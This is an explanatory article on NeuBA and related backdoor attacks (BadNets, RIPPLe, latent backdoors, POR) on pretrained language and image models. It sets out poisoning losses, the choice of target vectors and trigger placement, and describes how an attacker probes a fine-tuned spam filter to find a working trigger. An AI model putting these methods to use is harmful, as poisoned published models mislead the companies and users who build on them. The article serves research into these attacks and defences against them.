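# NeuBA: backdoors in pretrained models that survive fine-tuning

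## Downloaded pretrained models and the backdoors they can carry

NeuBA (neuron-level backdoor attack) hides unwanted behaviour in a neural network that other people will download and build on. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Red Alarm for Pre-Trained Models*. The tampered network works normally on ordinary inputs. When an input contains a mark that the attacker chose in advance, the network produces one fixed output, and a system built on it then tends to give one fixed answer, whatever else the input contains. The attacker does not need to know anything about that system beforehand.

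### How a downloaded model becomes a spam filter

Training a large network from scratch takes more computing than most organisations can afford, so they start with a *pretrained model*, a neural network that someone else trained on a large, general dataset and published for others to adapt. For text, the classic examples are BERT, which Google released in 2018, and RoBERTa, Facebook's retrained version of it. Their makers trained them to fill in missing words in ordinary prose. This gives them a general ability to represent text, but a user has to add to the network before it can sort texts into categories.

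A small email provider that wants a spam filter can download BERT's weights, the roughly 110 million numbers that determine what the network computes, from a public site such as Hugging Face. For each email, BERT then produces a vector called the *output representation*, which is a list of 768 numbers in the smaller of the two original versions. The provider adds a *classifier head*, a small layer with random initial weights, to turn the output representation into a label, here "spam" or "not spam". Ji, Zhang and colleagues, in *Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems* (2018), write the pretrained model as a function f and the head as a function g, so the finished filter gives an email x the label g(f(x)).

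Because g starts with random weights, the labels mean nothing at first. The provider therefore *fine-tunes* the model by continuing the training on emails that its staff have marked as spam or not spam, adjusting the weights slightly after each batch to reduce the errors. Fine-tuning usually changes all the parameters of both f and g. Some users freeze part or all of f to save computing, and the frozen layers keep exactly the weights their publisher gave them.

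Before the filter goes live, the provider measures its *clean accuracy*, its accuracy on ordinary inputs without triggers. A good score is no evidence against a *backdoor*, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a *trigger*. In text, a trigger is typically a rare word or string of letters, and in images it is a small patch. The provider's test emails almost certainly lack the trigger, so the backdoor has no effect during the test. Researchers who know the trigger can measure the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of inputs not belonging to a label that the system assigns to that label once the trigger is added. If the filter passes 970 of 1,000 spam emails containing the trigger, the ASR for "not spam" is 97%.

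Developers have long built on other people's weights. Ji and colleagues looked through 16,167 machine-learning projects that were active on GitHub in 2016 and found 2,220 that used at least one of five popular pretrained image models. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that American startups and Fortune 500 companies are adopting Chinese models with downloadable weights because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which ran the congressional investigation behind that story jointly with a second committee, warns that companies can adapt such a model, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing its origin. Most of these models are far larger than BERT and generate text, so their popularity is evidence that companies download pretrained models, but not that NeuBA would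 work on them.

### What the attacker can and cannot do

A threat model states what an attacker knows and controls. In NeuBA's threat model, the attacker publishes a pretrained model and has no control over it afterward. The user chooses the task, collects the data, designs the head and fine-tunes the model, and the attacker sees none of this. Later, the attacker can send inputs to the finished system and observe its answers.

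NeuBA ties each trigger to a *target vector*, the output representation that the attacker assigns to that trigger (other papers write "predefined vector", PV or POR). The user's classifier head determines which label a target vector gets, and the attacker chooses the vectors before that head exists. The attacker therefore needs to find out which label each trigger produces. For example, a trigger might push emails towards "spam" when a spammer wants them classified as legitimate.

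*LMSanitator* (Wei, Meng and colleagues, 2023) describes a possible attack on a spam filter. The attacker uploads a tampered model, advertises it as optimised for spam detection and waits for a provider to adopt it. The attacker then queries the provider's filter to find out whether it carries the backdoor, selects a trigger that gets messages through and inserts it into the spam. With a public email service, these queries might take little more than opening an account and sending it test messages. The threat model is a poor fit for a classifier used inside a company's internal workflow, because an outsider would see much less of its behaviour.

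Poisoning the model takes little compute, because the attacker can start from an existing open model. Wei and colleagues poisoned RoBERTa-base in under 25 minutes and RoBERTa-large in under 70 on an RTX 3090, a graphics card for gaming PCs. Their paper is mainly about users who freeze the downloaded model and train only a small set of extra parameters, but the poisoning time does not depend on what users do with the model afterwards.

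Getting people to download the poisoned copy is probably the harder part. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, suggest that an attacker could pretend to run a mirror of standard weights or offer a version for a specialised field. Wei and colleagues thought it impractical for Hugging Face to review every model, since the site held more than 60,000 when they wrote and anybody could add another. These are plausible routes for an attack rather than records of real incidents.

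### Earlier attacks, by what the attacker had to know

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) made backdoors in neural networks a research subject. Its main attacker is an outside trainer hired by a user who lacks computing power. The user sends a training dataset, gets back a set of weights, and accepts them if they are accurate enough on some held-back examples. The dishonest trainer, who has the user's data and knows every label, poisons the dataset by adding examples that carry a trigger and a wrong label. Gu and colleagues used this method to build a classifier of American street signs that mistook a stop sign with a sticker on it, such as a yellow Post-it note, for a speed limit sign. Its accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less than one percentage point.

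Gu and colleagues also tested what happens when a user downloads the poisoned model and adapts it. They retrained their classifier for American signs to recognise Swedish ones, and accuracy was still 25% worse on average when the trigger was in the picture. But the attacker could no longer control which mistakes the model made, and much of the later research tried to restore that control.

In 2018, Ji and colleagues planted backdoors in a pretrained feature extractor f, each for a single input. Their attacker doesn't know the classifier g, the user's data, or whether the user will fine-tune the whole system or only g. The attacker starts with the input that the system should misclassify, such as their own portrait, and a reference input from the target class, such as a photograph of the person they want to impersonate. They then change a small subset of the weights in f so that the first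 input's features resemble the second's, and any reasonable g will tend to treat the two alike. The attack succeeded 97% of the time on face recognition. In a speech recognition test, it changed accuracy on all other inputs by less than 0.2%. The backdoor responds only to the chosen input and slightly blurred or noisy versions of it, so an attacker cannot add the trigger to a new message or another person's face.

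Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, found a way to make a trigger work in models later adapted from the one attacked. Their example is a face recognition model that has never seen Elon Musk. The attacker collects photographs of Musk and temporarily adds him to the model as a class. The attacker then computes a trigger pattern and adjusts the weights until any face with the pattern produces, at some layer inside the network, nearly the same values as a real photograph of Musk. Finally, the attacker removes the class. The published model has no label for Musk, so a search for suspicious labels finds nothing. If a company later adapts the model to recognise a group of people that includes Musk, its training adds the missing label and completes the backdoor. Yao and colleagues call this a latent backdoor.

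An attacker can plant a latent backdoor without access to the company's data or training, but needs samples of the target class. The user must also include that class and keep some layers frozen. Yao and colleagues considered frozen layers a fair assumption because publishers commonly recommend which layers to freeze, and tutorials from Google and Facebook at the time suggested retraining only the final layer. Of the four defences they tested, only training more layers disrupted the attack, and this may reduce accuracy. The need for frozen layers seriously limits the attack on text models, since users of BERT normally fine-tune every weight.

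Kurita and colleagues took on exactly that case. Their attacker picks a target class, such as "not spam", and a few rare words as triggers, and then has to anticipate the fine-tuning that the user will do. In the stronger version of the attack, the attacker has the full dataset on which the user will train. In the weaker version the attacker has a proxy dataset, one for a similar task from a different source. The method, RIPPLe, looks for weights θ that minimise

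$$L_P(\theta) + \lambda \max\big(0,\; -\nabla L_P(\theta)^{\top}\, \nabla L_{FT}(\theta)\big)$$

L_P is the poisoning loss, which is low when the model assigns texts containing a trigger to the target class. L_FT is the loss that the user will minimise during fine-tuning, which the attacker estimates from whatever data is available. Each gradient ∇ gives the direction in which its loss rises fastest. If the inner product of the two gradients is negative, a small fine-tuning step raises the poisoning loss and so weakens the backdoor without the user knowing. The second term penalises weights for which this happens, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A fuller version, RIPPLES, first replaces the trigger words' vectors with the average vector of ten words associated with the target class, such as "great" and "amazing" for positive reviews. Because the triggers rarely occur in the user's data,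 fine-tuning leaves their vectors almost unchanged.

RIPPLe showed its clearest advantage over BadNets-style poisoning when the attack used IMDb film reviews as proxy data and the model was then fine-tuned on SST-2, a standard set of sentences labelled by sentiment. After fine-tuning, BadNets-style poisoning caused only 14.5% of negative sentences to be classified as positive, and clean accuracy fell to 83.1%. RIPPLe reached 99.8%, with clean accuracy of 92.7%, compared with 92.9% for an untampered model. With Yelp or Amazon reviews as the proxy, the BadNets-style method also reached 100%, so RIPPLe's extra mathematics was not always necessary. Kurita and colleagues also tested a spam filter, fine-tuning on Enron emails with a different spam dataset as the proxy. The Enron emails average 328 words, and the attack inserted 30 trigger words into each, which a human reader would surely notice.

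The attacker still needs to know the label. An attacker who does not know that the user's system will have a class called "not spam" cannot write down L_P.

### The gap that NeuBA addresses

Security researchers often call an attack white-box, grey-box or black-box, according to how much the attacker knows about the target. For attacks on fine-tuned models, the target is the user's task. A white-box attacker has the task's data, like the contractor in BadNets. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, like Kurita and colleagues' attacker with a proxy dataset. A black-box attacker knows nothing about the task. NeuBA is a black-box attack, since according to *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* it works without any knowledge of the tasks that users will fine-tune the model for. A backdoor planted without this knowledge is called a *task-agnostic backdoor*.

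The three boxes make the gap look wider than it was. Ji and colleagues' attacker already needed neither the user's data nor the user's classifier. Yao and colleagues had already tied a portable trigger to values inside the network instead of to a label, which is a good part of NeuBA's idea. But in both attacks the attacker still has to start by choosing a class and have samples of it. In NeuBA the attacker needs no class, and instead trains the model to produce an arbitrary target vector whenever the trigger is present. The user's fine-tuning then attaches some label to that vector. The same poisoned model can therefore threaten a spam filter, a sentiment classifier and a task that nobody has thought of yet. However, the attacker can't choose the label in advance, and so plants several triggers with contrasting vectors in the hope that one of them will lead to the label wanted.

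The nine authors, among them Zhengyan Zhang, Guangxuan Xiao and Zhiyuan Liu, came from Tsinghua University and Huawei. They posted the first version on the preprint server arXiv on 18 January 2021, and a version appeared the same year at a workshop of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The journal *Machine Intelligence Research* published the final article in March 2023. In its abstract, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2023) write that NeuBA "can well control" the predictions for inputs with a trigger, a slightly weaker claim than the workshop abstract's "absolutely controls". The last arXiv revision, from October 2023, keeps "absolutely".

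The group also put backdoored BERT and RoBERTa checkpoints (saved sets of weights) on Hugging Face, where other researchers could test defences on them. The RoBERTa one, thunlp's *neuba-roberta*, looks like any other model on the site, with a 501-megabyte weights file and the usual configuration and vocabulary files. This type of weights file can hide malicious code, so Hugging Face automatically lists the Python components that it calls on when it loads. All four entries for this file are routine, because NeuBA adds no code to a model and the backdoor consists entirely of the values of ordinary weights.

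## How NeuBA links triggers to fixed outputs, and what weakens the link

The attacker sets those weights by ordinary training, with one task added to the usual one. The attack relies on the way the finished system computes a label:

$$y = g(f(x))$$

The head g receives only the output representation f(x), so two emails with the same representation get the same label, even if their wording differs. An attacker who makes f(x) identical for every input with a given trigger therefore ensures that those inputs all get the same label, and can do this before anyone has chosen the labels.

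### Training the model on two tasks at once

The attacker starts from a clean pretrained model and trains it further to reduce the loss

$$L = L_{PT} + L_{BD}$$

L_PT is the pretraining loss, which for BERT measures how badly the model fills in missing words. Keeping it in the sum preserves the general ability that makes the model worth downloading. L_BD is the backdoor loss. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Patronus*, write the backdoor loss for this whole family of attacks in a common form, which in the notation used here is

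$$L_{BD} = \sum_{t}\sum_{x} d\big(f(x \oplus t),\; v_t\big)$$

Here x ⊕ t is the input x with trigger t inserted, v_t is the target vector for that trigger, and d is a distance, such as the mean squared difference between two vectors. The loss is zero only when every input containing t has exactly v_t as its output representation.

L_BD creates the backdoor, but without L_PT, a model with one trigger could reach a low loss by producing v_t for every input, which would make it useless and easy to spot. Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021) describe this failure in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, which presents a similar attack that protects clean text by comparing the model with a frozen copy of the original.

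Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of such training on BERT using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. In a clean BERT, adding the trigger to a text hardly changed its output representation (0.97). In the backdoored one, adding the trigger turned the representation almost at right angles to the original (0.08). Different texts containing the trigger had nearly identical representations (0.99), so the rest of the text has very little influence on what the head receives once the trigger is present.

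To find out where the link was, Shen and colleagues exchanged parts between a clean BERT and one that they had backdoored. When they gave the backdoored model the clean model's word vectors, texts with triggers still produced the malicious output, with a similarity of 1.00. When they kept the backdoored word vectors and replaced the later layers with clean ones, the similarity dropped to −0.02. The link was therefore in the layers that combine words, whereas Kurita and colleagues' RIPPLES had relied partly on replacing the triggers' word vectors. In the sentence "I love the uw movie", with "uw" as the trigger, the position whose output goes to the head drew heavily on the letter "u" from the seventh layer to the twelfth in the backdoored model, but drew little on it in the clean model.

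### Which label a trigger gets

The attacker can't predict the label because, as Shen and colleagues point out, the head varies with the dataset, the random starting weights and the fine-tuning run. In the experiments of *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, the label for a trigger could change with the random seed, which determines the head's starting weights, even when the model and task stayed the same. This makes sense because the user's data train the head on ordinary output representations, and the target vectors lie far from those. Two heads that give the same labels to nearly all ordinary representations can still label a target vector differently.

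Several triggers with different target vectors improve the attacker's odds. The backdoored BERT that the NeuBA researchers published has six triggers, all mathematical symbols, including ≈ and ⊗. The journal abstract of *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* describes the vectors' values as "contrastive", and Zhao and colleagues call the vectors "alternately orthogonalized" (orthogonal vectors are at right angles to each other).

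Shen and colleagues make the clearest argument for a particular choice of target vectors, recommending opposite ones. Suppose a two-class head computes the score w · v + b from an output representation v, and assigns one label if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. The attacker knows neither the weights w nor the bias b. But if one trigger has the target vector v and another has −v, their scores are w · v + b and −w · v + b. Unless the bias is large, one score is positive and the other negative whatever w is, so the two triggers produce different labels.

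In this example with invented numbers, output representations have four values instead of 768, and the head has weights (0.4, −0.1, 0.3, 0.2) and bias 0.1. A positive score means "not spam".

| Target vector | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.4 − 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.9 | not spam |
| (−1, −1, −1, −1) | −0.4 + 0.1 − 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.1 = −0.7 | spam |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7 | not spam |
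| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.1 = −0.1 | spam |

The first two vectors are opposites and get opposite labels. The last two are both at right angles to the first, but only one shares its label. An orthogonal vector therefore gives the attacker another chance to get the other label. Using an opposite vector almost guarantees it. The scores of two opposite vectors add up to 2b, so they have different signs only if w · v is larger in size than b. With a bias of 1.0 instead of 0.1, the first two scores would be 1.8 and 0.2, and both triggers would mean "not spam".

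The argument is weaker with more than two classes, since there is no single opposite label. Shen and colleagues tested two ways of spacing the vectors and measured the share of a task's labels that at least one trigger could reach, averaged over ten runs. With nine vectors that changed gradually from all −1 to all 1, the triggers reached 75% of the labels in a four-class news task and 45.6% in a nine-class YouTube task. With eight vectors spread evenly over the space, they reached 95% and 67.8%, and using sixteen raised the YouTube figure to 82%.

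Those numbers show that evenly spaced target vectors did about as well as chance. If eight triggers each landed on one of four classes at random, with every class equally likely, they would reach about 90% of the labels on average. For nine classes, eight triggers would reach about 61% and sixteen about 85%. This comparison is rough, because vectors picked at random might do worse, as several could land in one large class. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *UOR*, similarly argue that hand-picked target vectors in general may cover the space unevenly and miss some labels.

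Once the system is running, the attacker tries the planted triggers in turn, as *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) describes, until one reliably produces the wanted label. Du and colleagues found that a trigger sent alone sometimes produces an output representation in a different region from a text containing it, so they inserted each trigger into many texts and took the most common prediction. An attacker testing six triggers on a spam filter, in five messages each, would need only thirty emails.

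### Why the link may outlast fine-tuning

NeuBA gives three related reasons why the link should survive fine-tuning: fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, the user's data rarely contain the triggers, and a large model has more capacity than a typical task needs.

The rarity of the triggers probably matters most. Fine-tuning adjusts weights to reduce errors on the user's examples. If no example contains ≈, the model's response to ≈ doesn't affect the loss, so training doesn't push directly against the backdoor. The response can still change by accident, because the same weights also process ordinary words. This damage is limited because fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly and the network has enough spare capacity to learn the user's task without rewriting the part that responds to the trigger. Pruning defences try to remove little-used neurons, which should weaken the backdoor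 if it occupies them.

Zhao and colleagues argue that fine-tuning inevitably shifts a model's output representations, enough to defeat defences that rely on detecting fixed malicious outputs. They also describe these backdoors as highly persistent. The two claims can both be true, because a representation can move some distance before the predicted label changes.

With the invented head from the table, suppose fine-tuning moves the first trigger's output representation from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (0.9, 0.8, 1.0, 0.9). The score drops only from 0.9 to 0.36 − 0.08 + 0.30 + 0.18 + 0.1 = 0.86, so the label is still "not spam". The label can't change unless at least one of the four values moves by 0.9 or more from its original value. The trigger with the target vector (1, 1, −1, −1) is much more fragile because its score of −0.1 is close to the boundary. A move to (1, 1, −0.7, −0.8) raises the score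 to 0.03 and changes the label. Triggers in the same poisoned model can therefore differ a lot in how well they survive fine-tuning. This example keeps the head fixed for simplicity, but real fine-tuning changes the head too.

### What weakens or strengthens the link

Fine-tuning weakens the backdoor when the trigger is common enough to appear in the user's data. On the Enron spam task, *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* reports an attack success rate (ASR) below 20% for such triggers. An email that contains the trigger produces nearly the same output representation whether it is spam or not, so the head cannot classify it properly. This increases the training loss, which fine-tuning reduces by making the representation depend on the rest of the text again.

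Shen and colleagues' results complicate this account. They used nine ordinary English words as triggers, fine-tuned the model on 8,000 Amazon reviews, and measured how many copies of a trigger it took, on average, to change a review's label. The word "the" appeared 40,124 times in the fine-tuning data but needed only 1.72 copies, while "useful" appeared 128 times and needed 3.46. A word's connection to the task seemed to matter more than its frequency. In a separate test with sentiment words, "great" needed 8.40 copies and "bad" 14.8, while the neutral word "can" needed 2.13.

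The way they planted the triggers may partly explain this. They put five copies into each poisoned text, and the resulting model produced the target vector for "the" only when a text contained enough copies of the word. Most reviews would then not activate the backdoor during fine-tuning, so the training would do little to undo it. The Enron result therefore still holds for triggers that a user's data activate, but being common does not automatically make a word safe.

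NeuBA assumes that fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly. Whether this holds depends partly on the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. BERT users normally choose a very small rate, such as the 0.00002 that Du and colleagues used. In NeuBA's experiments, higher rates reduced the ASR in BERT but had much less effect in VGG, an older type of image-recognition network. Users can't simply raise the rate as a precaution, because large adjustments can also destroy the general knowledge that made the pretrained model useful.

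More data can have a similar effect. Shen and colleagues backdoored a model with their own method, then fine-tuned it on datasets of 1,000 to 512,000 Amazon reviews. Most triggers worked about equally well on the smaller datasets and began to weaken at around 128,000 reviews. At 512,000, the attack no longer worked. Repeating the same data had much less effect. Over 25 passes through one dataset, most triggers lost some strength early and then levelled off, which suggests that the weights need new examples, not just more training, to keep changing.

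Shen and colleagues also found that most classification datasets on Hugging Face had fewer than 100,000 examples. By that measure, most users would not have enough data to remove the backdoor by accident. A large email company with millions of labelled messages might, but the small provider in the spam example almost certainly wouldn't. These thresholds come from one task and a related attack, so NeuBA's could be considerably lower or higher.

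Many image networks, unlike BERT, use batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network using averages over groups of inputs. *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* reports that with batch normalisation, all the triggers can lead to the same class. The triggers then still control the prediction, but the attacker can no longer choose between labels.

Shifting all output representations by the same amount would have this effect. In the four-value example, adding 1 to every value turns (1, 1, 1, 1) into (2, 2, 2, 2) and its opposite into (0, 0, 0, 0). The scores become 1.7 and 0.1, so both triggers now lead to "not spam". This is only one way it could happen, but it shows that vectors chosen as opposites can end up on the same side of the head's boundary.

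The attacker can compensate for a weakened link by repeating the trigger. On the SST-2 sentiment task, using five copies instead of one raised NeuBA's ASR from 93.05% to 97.49% for the label that was harder to reach. Repetition should matter more in long texts, where Shen and colleagues observed that a single trigger usually has no effect. Repetition also makes the attack easier to notice. SST-2 sentences average about 23 words, so five added symbols make up nearly a fifth of the modified sentence.

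The number of copies of a trigger used in poisoning also affects how many are needed later to change a label. When Shen and colleagues put nine copies into each poisoned text, they later needed about ten on average, compared with 1.23 when they had put in one. They suspect the model learns to depend on the repetition.

### Limits of the design

NeuBA works only if the classifier reads the output representation that the attack poisoned. For BERT, this is normally the vector at a special marker placed before the first word. Some users instead average the vectors of all the words, and a backdoor confined to the marker's vector would then control only a small part of the classifier's input. For tasks that label each word separately, such as finding the names in a text, Du and colleagues instead attach the target vector to the trigger word's own output. Text generation has no classifier head to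 exploit in this way, and Shen and colleagues left it to future work.

The number of triggers also limits the attacker. Each trigger leads to at most one label, so six triggers can reach at most six labels. If a company uses the model to sort customer messages into twenty categories, at least fourteen are out of the attacker's reach, and more if several triggers lead to the same category. An attacker who only wants a message misclassified has a far easier job, because any trigger that leads to a wrong category will do.

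## Success rates in the authors' tests and later ones, and the attacks that followed

The main tests of NeuBA use tasks with only two labels, for which six triggers are plenty. The later version of *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* covers four pretrained models: BERT and RoBERTa for text, and VGG and ViT for images. ViT, the Vision Transformer, uses an architecture like BERT's for images. The text tasks are judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) and recognising offensive tweets (OLID) and spam (Enron). The image tasks are telling organic from recyclable waste, cats from dogs, and one German traffic sign from another.

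The researchers planted six triggers in each model, fine-tuned it with five random seeds per task and averaged the results. They compared NeuBA with BadNets and with Softmax Attack, which leaves the pretrained model untouched and searches for an input pattern likely to mislead any classifier built on it.

### Results in the original paper

These are the text models' ASR for each label (mean and standard deviation, in per cent) and their performance on clean inputs. Clean performance is accuracy for SST-2 and macro F1 for the other two tasks. Macro F1 gives both classes equal weight.

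| Model and task | ASR, first label | ASR, second label | Clean score, NeuBA | Clean score, untampered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | positive: 100.0 ± 0.0 | negative: 93.0 ± 13.7 | 93.2 | 93.6 |
| BERT, OLID | offensive: 99.9 ± 0.2 | not offensive: 91.9 ± 16.2 | 80.7 | 80.7 |
| BERT, Enron | spam: 99.2 ± 1.2 | not spam: 92.5 ± 14.5 | 98.7 | 98.7 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | positive: 96.7 ± 6.5 | negative: 99.7 ± 0.6 | 95.5 | 95.4 |
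| RoBERTa, OLID | offensive: 100.0 ± 0.0 | not offensive: 100.0 ± 0.0 | 80.6 | 80.4 |
| RoBERTa, Enron | spam: 100.0 ± 0.0 | not spam: 100.0 ± 0.0 | 98.6 | 98.6 |

The attack had a 100% success rate on both image models for every label in every run, and their clean accuracy was no lower than that of untampered models. BadNets did about as well on text (96.2% to 100%), but it lowered BERT's clean score on OLID from 80.7 to 77.9. Softmax Attack never exceeded 30.4% on text. An attacker who knew nothing about the task was therefore about as successful as one who could tamper with the user's data.

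The table gives the ASR of only the most successful trigger for each label. The researchers first gave the finished classifier each trigger on its own to see which label it produced. They then added the trigger to test inputs with other labels and counted how many changed to that label. The reported figures are a reasonable measure of the danger, because an attacker who can query the system would also pick the best trigger, but they are weak evidence of how well a typical trigger survives fine-tuning.

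The large standard deviations for BERT seem to come from single bad runs. For the "not offensive" label, four runs at 100% and one at about 60% would give almost exactly the mean of 91.9% and standard deviation of 16.2 points. The SST-2 and Enron figures fit the same pattern, with the bad run at around 65%. So the attacker usually had complete control over both labels, but occasionally one label had no reliable trigger.

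The paper's first version lists text results of 99.2% for "not spam" and 92.5% for "spam", while the later version swaps the two labels. The difference matters because a spammer needs the "not spam" label to get a message delivered. The later naming is presumably a correction, although one sentence in that version still uses the old names.

The first version also used different image models, ResNet and DenseNet, on tasks with 10 to 43 classes. It reported 100% ASR throughout, but only for the best trigger, whichever label that trigger produced. It left the question of how many labels an attacker could reach to future work. Clean performance also fell more. On a task with 43 kinds of traffic sign, macro F1 fell from 90.6 to 87.7 for ResNet and from 95.0 to 91.6 for DenseNet.

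Those perfect scores may have hidden a serious weakness. Both networks use batch normalisation, which can make all the triggers lead to the same class. When the researchers tested a VGG network with batch normalisation on the waste and traffic sign tasks, NeuBA reached 100% for one label but had no trigger for the other. A score based only on the best trigger would therefore be perfect on both tasks. On the cats and dogs task, NeuBA reached 53.7% for one label and 80.0% for the other.

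### Retests by other researchers

Shen and colleagues downloaded the backdoored BERT that the NeuBA researchers had released and measured the attack success rate (ASR) of all six triggers after fine-tuning. The symbol ≡ had an ASR of 98.7%, but the other five ranged from 6.5% to 29.8%, and the average was 31.0%. When Shen and colleagues planted the same six symbols with their own attack, the average was 78.3% and the lowest ASR was 59.8%.

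Averaging explains much of the gap between 31.0% and the original results, since the best trigger did as well as expected from the original paper. But a two-label task requires a strong trigger for each label, and the original paper reports over 90% for both. If the retest used such a task, which the comparison doesn't specify, the released model had a strong trigger for one label, but its best trigger for the other succeeded at most 29.8% of the time. Shen and colleagues also trained two models using NeuBA's method. The triggers in these models averaged 30.6% and 36.1%, and the second-best triggers reached 54.3% and 76.5%.

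The amount of fine-tuning probably doesn't explain the difference. Shen and colleagues normally used 8,000 examples, compared with more than 67,000 for SST-2 in the original tests, and less fine-tuning should help a backdoor survive. The position of the trigger may matter more. The ASR test put one trigger at the start of the text, where ≡ almost always worked. But the minimum number of copies of ≡ needed to change a label averaged 4.38. Shen and colleagues normally scatter copies at random positions, so ≡ may have been much weaker in the middle of a text.

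Zhao and colleagues planted NeuBA in BERT and measured its success rate on nine tasks before testing their defence, Patronus. They did the same with Shen and colleagues' attack, usually called POR. The table shows seven of the tasks, ordered by the average text length Shen and colleagues give for each dataset. The "untampered" column shows how often a clean model makes the same mistakes, so only the excess over that rate is due to the backdoor.

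| Task | Average words | Untampered (%) | NeuBA (%) | POR, evenly spread vectors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, sentiment | 23 | 8.0 | 75.9 | 99.6 |
| Twitter, abuse | 37 | 7.4 | 26.9 | 99.7 |
| OLID, offensive tweets | 38 | 30.9 | 87.9 | 100.0 |
| Yelp, star ratings | 167 | 12.1 | 23.8 | 95.4 |
| IMDB, sentiment | 299 | 9.3 | 11.2 | 99.7 |
| Enron, spam | 327 | 0.4 | 31.5 | 35.4 |
| Ling-Spam, spam | 884 | 4.1 | 40.9 | 98.1 |

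NeuBA had almost no effect on IMDB's long film reviews. Length clearly matters, since NeuBA did far better on the short SST-2 sentences, where the task is also to classify sentiment. But length doesn't fully explain the result, because NeuBA did worse on short Twitter posts than on the longest emails, and POR worked almost perfectly on IMDB.

Length can't explain the disagreement over Enron either, because the original paper reports 92.5% and 99.2% on the same long emails. Zhao and colleagues don't say whether their figures are for the best trigger or the average one. If 31.5% is an average, one trigger could still have worked very well, as one does in the released checkpoint. They also used different triggers. Some of their sets contain short strings such as "ak" and "ev", which could occur in business emails, and fine-tuning tends to weaken a trigger that occurs in the user's data. POR's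 unusually poor result on Enron would fit this explanation too.

Results conflict most sharply on images. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) planted NeuBA in ResNet-50 and fine-tuned the whole network to recognise 45 kinds of scene in aerial photographs. Fine-tuning in effect removed the backdoor. The trigger caused errors on 97.8% of images before fine-tuning and 7.5% afterwards. On a second set of aerial photographs, the model misclassified 12.7% of images with the trigger, compared with its ordinary error rate of 12.3%.

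Jin and colleagues attribute such failures to NeuBA's reliance on frozen layers, but the original researchers fine-tuned every parameter and still reached 100%. The choice of model doesn't fully explain the failures either, because NeuBA also failed in Jin and colleagues' tests on two vision transformers, the architecture on which it had scored 100% in the original paper. Triggers picking the wrong label can't be the cause, because Jin and colleagues counted any wrong answer as a success. Differences in how each group planted the backdoor or fine-tuned the model are more likely causes, but confirming this would take a side-by-side test.

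Some of these researchers also had an interest in the outcome. Shen and colleagues, like Jin and colleagues, were presenting a competing attack, and a weak NeuBA made theirs look better. But Shen and colleagues' figure of 31.0% comes from the released checkpoint, so a poor reimplementation can't explain it. Zhao and colleagues had little reason to weaken NeuBA, because a defence looks more impressive against a strong attack. The original researchers wanted to raise an alarm and reported the best triggers. The results suggest that NeuBA can give an attacker one excellent trigger on BERT, but that most of its triggers are unreliable and often fail on long texts.

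### POR and other attacks on the output representation

POR stands for "predefined output representation", Shen and colleagues' term for a target vector. NeuBA continues the original training task, whereas POR trains the model to imitate a frozen copy of the clean model, except on inputs containing a trigger, for which the model learns to output a target vector.

Let T₀ be the output at the special marker that BERT's classifier reads, and T₁, T₂ and so on the outputs for the words. A prime marks the frozen model's outputs, and d is the mean squared difference between two vectors. For clean text, the loss is

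$$L_{clean} = \sum_{i} d(T_i, T_i')$$

and for text with trigger t it is

$$L_{trigger} = d(T_0, v_t) + \sum_{i \neq 0} d(T_i, T_i')$$

The first loss keeps every output normal when there is no trigger. The second moves the marker's output towards the target vector v_t and keeps all the word outputs normal. Comparing only the word outputs with those of a clean model would therefore show little difference, even on text with a trigger.

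Shen and colleagues built their gradual and even target vectors from blocks of equal values. For the gradual pattern, they divided the 768 values into eight blocks of 96. The first vector is all −1, and each later vector switches one more block to 1, starting with the first block, until the ninth vector is all 1. For the even pattern, they divided the values into three blocks of 256 and used all eight combinations of 1 and −1.

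The even pattern reached more labels in their tests because its vectors are more spread out. Neighbouring vectors in the gradual pattern agree on seven of eight blocks, so their cosine similarity is (7 − 1)/8 = 0.75, and a classifier will often give such similar vectors the same label. The closest vectors in the even pattern agree on two of three blocks, so their similarity is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. Every vector in the even pattern also has its exact opposite in the set, whereas the gradual pattern contains only one pair of opposites.

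POR worked on six kinds of language model, including XLNet and BART, which Zhao and colleagues found incompatible with NeuBA. Shen and colleagues also compared POR with RIPPLES, an earlier attack that needs a related dataset, after poisoning models with SST-2 data. On SST-2, both attacks needed one copy of the trigger to change a label. On IMDB, POR needed 1.53 copies on average and RIPPLES 4.03. When the user's task changed from classifying sentiment to detecting abusive tweets, POR needed 1.14 copies and RIPPLES 6.27. POR was weaker on long emails, where it needed about five or six copies.

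POR can also get around some of NeuBA's limits. Some users average all the word outputs instead of reading the marker, so Shen and colleagues tied the trigger to that average, and one or two copies of the trigger were usually enough. In a task that labels names in a text, they altered every word's output and cut the accuracy on names from 98.47% to zero. Triggers can also look ordinary. A single mention of "Don Quixote" changed the label of every test text in two tasks. Shen and colleagues labelled their uploaded models as backdoored to avoid harming anyone, and reported them to Hugging Face, which confirmed that the threat was serious.

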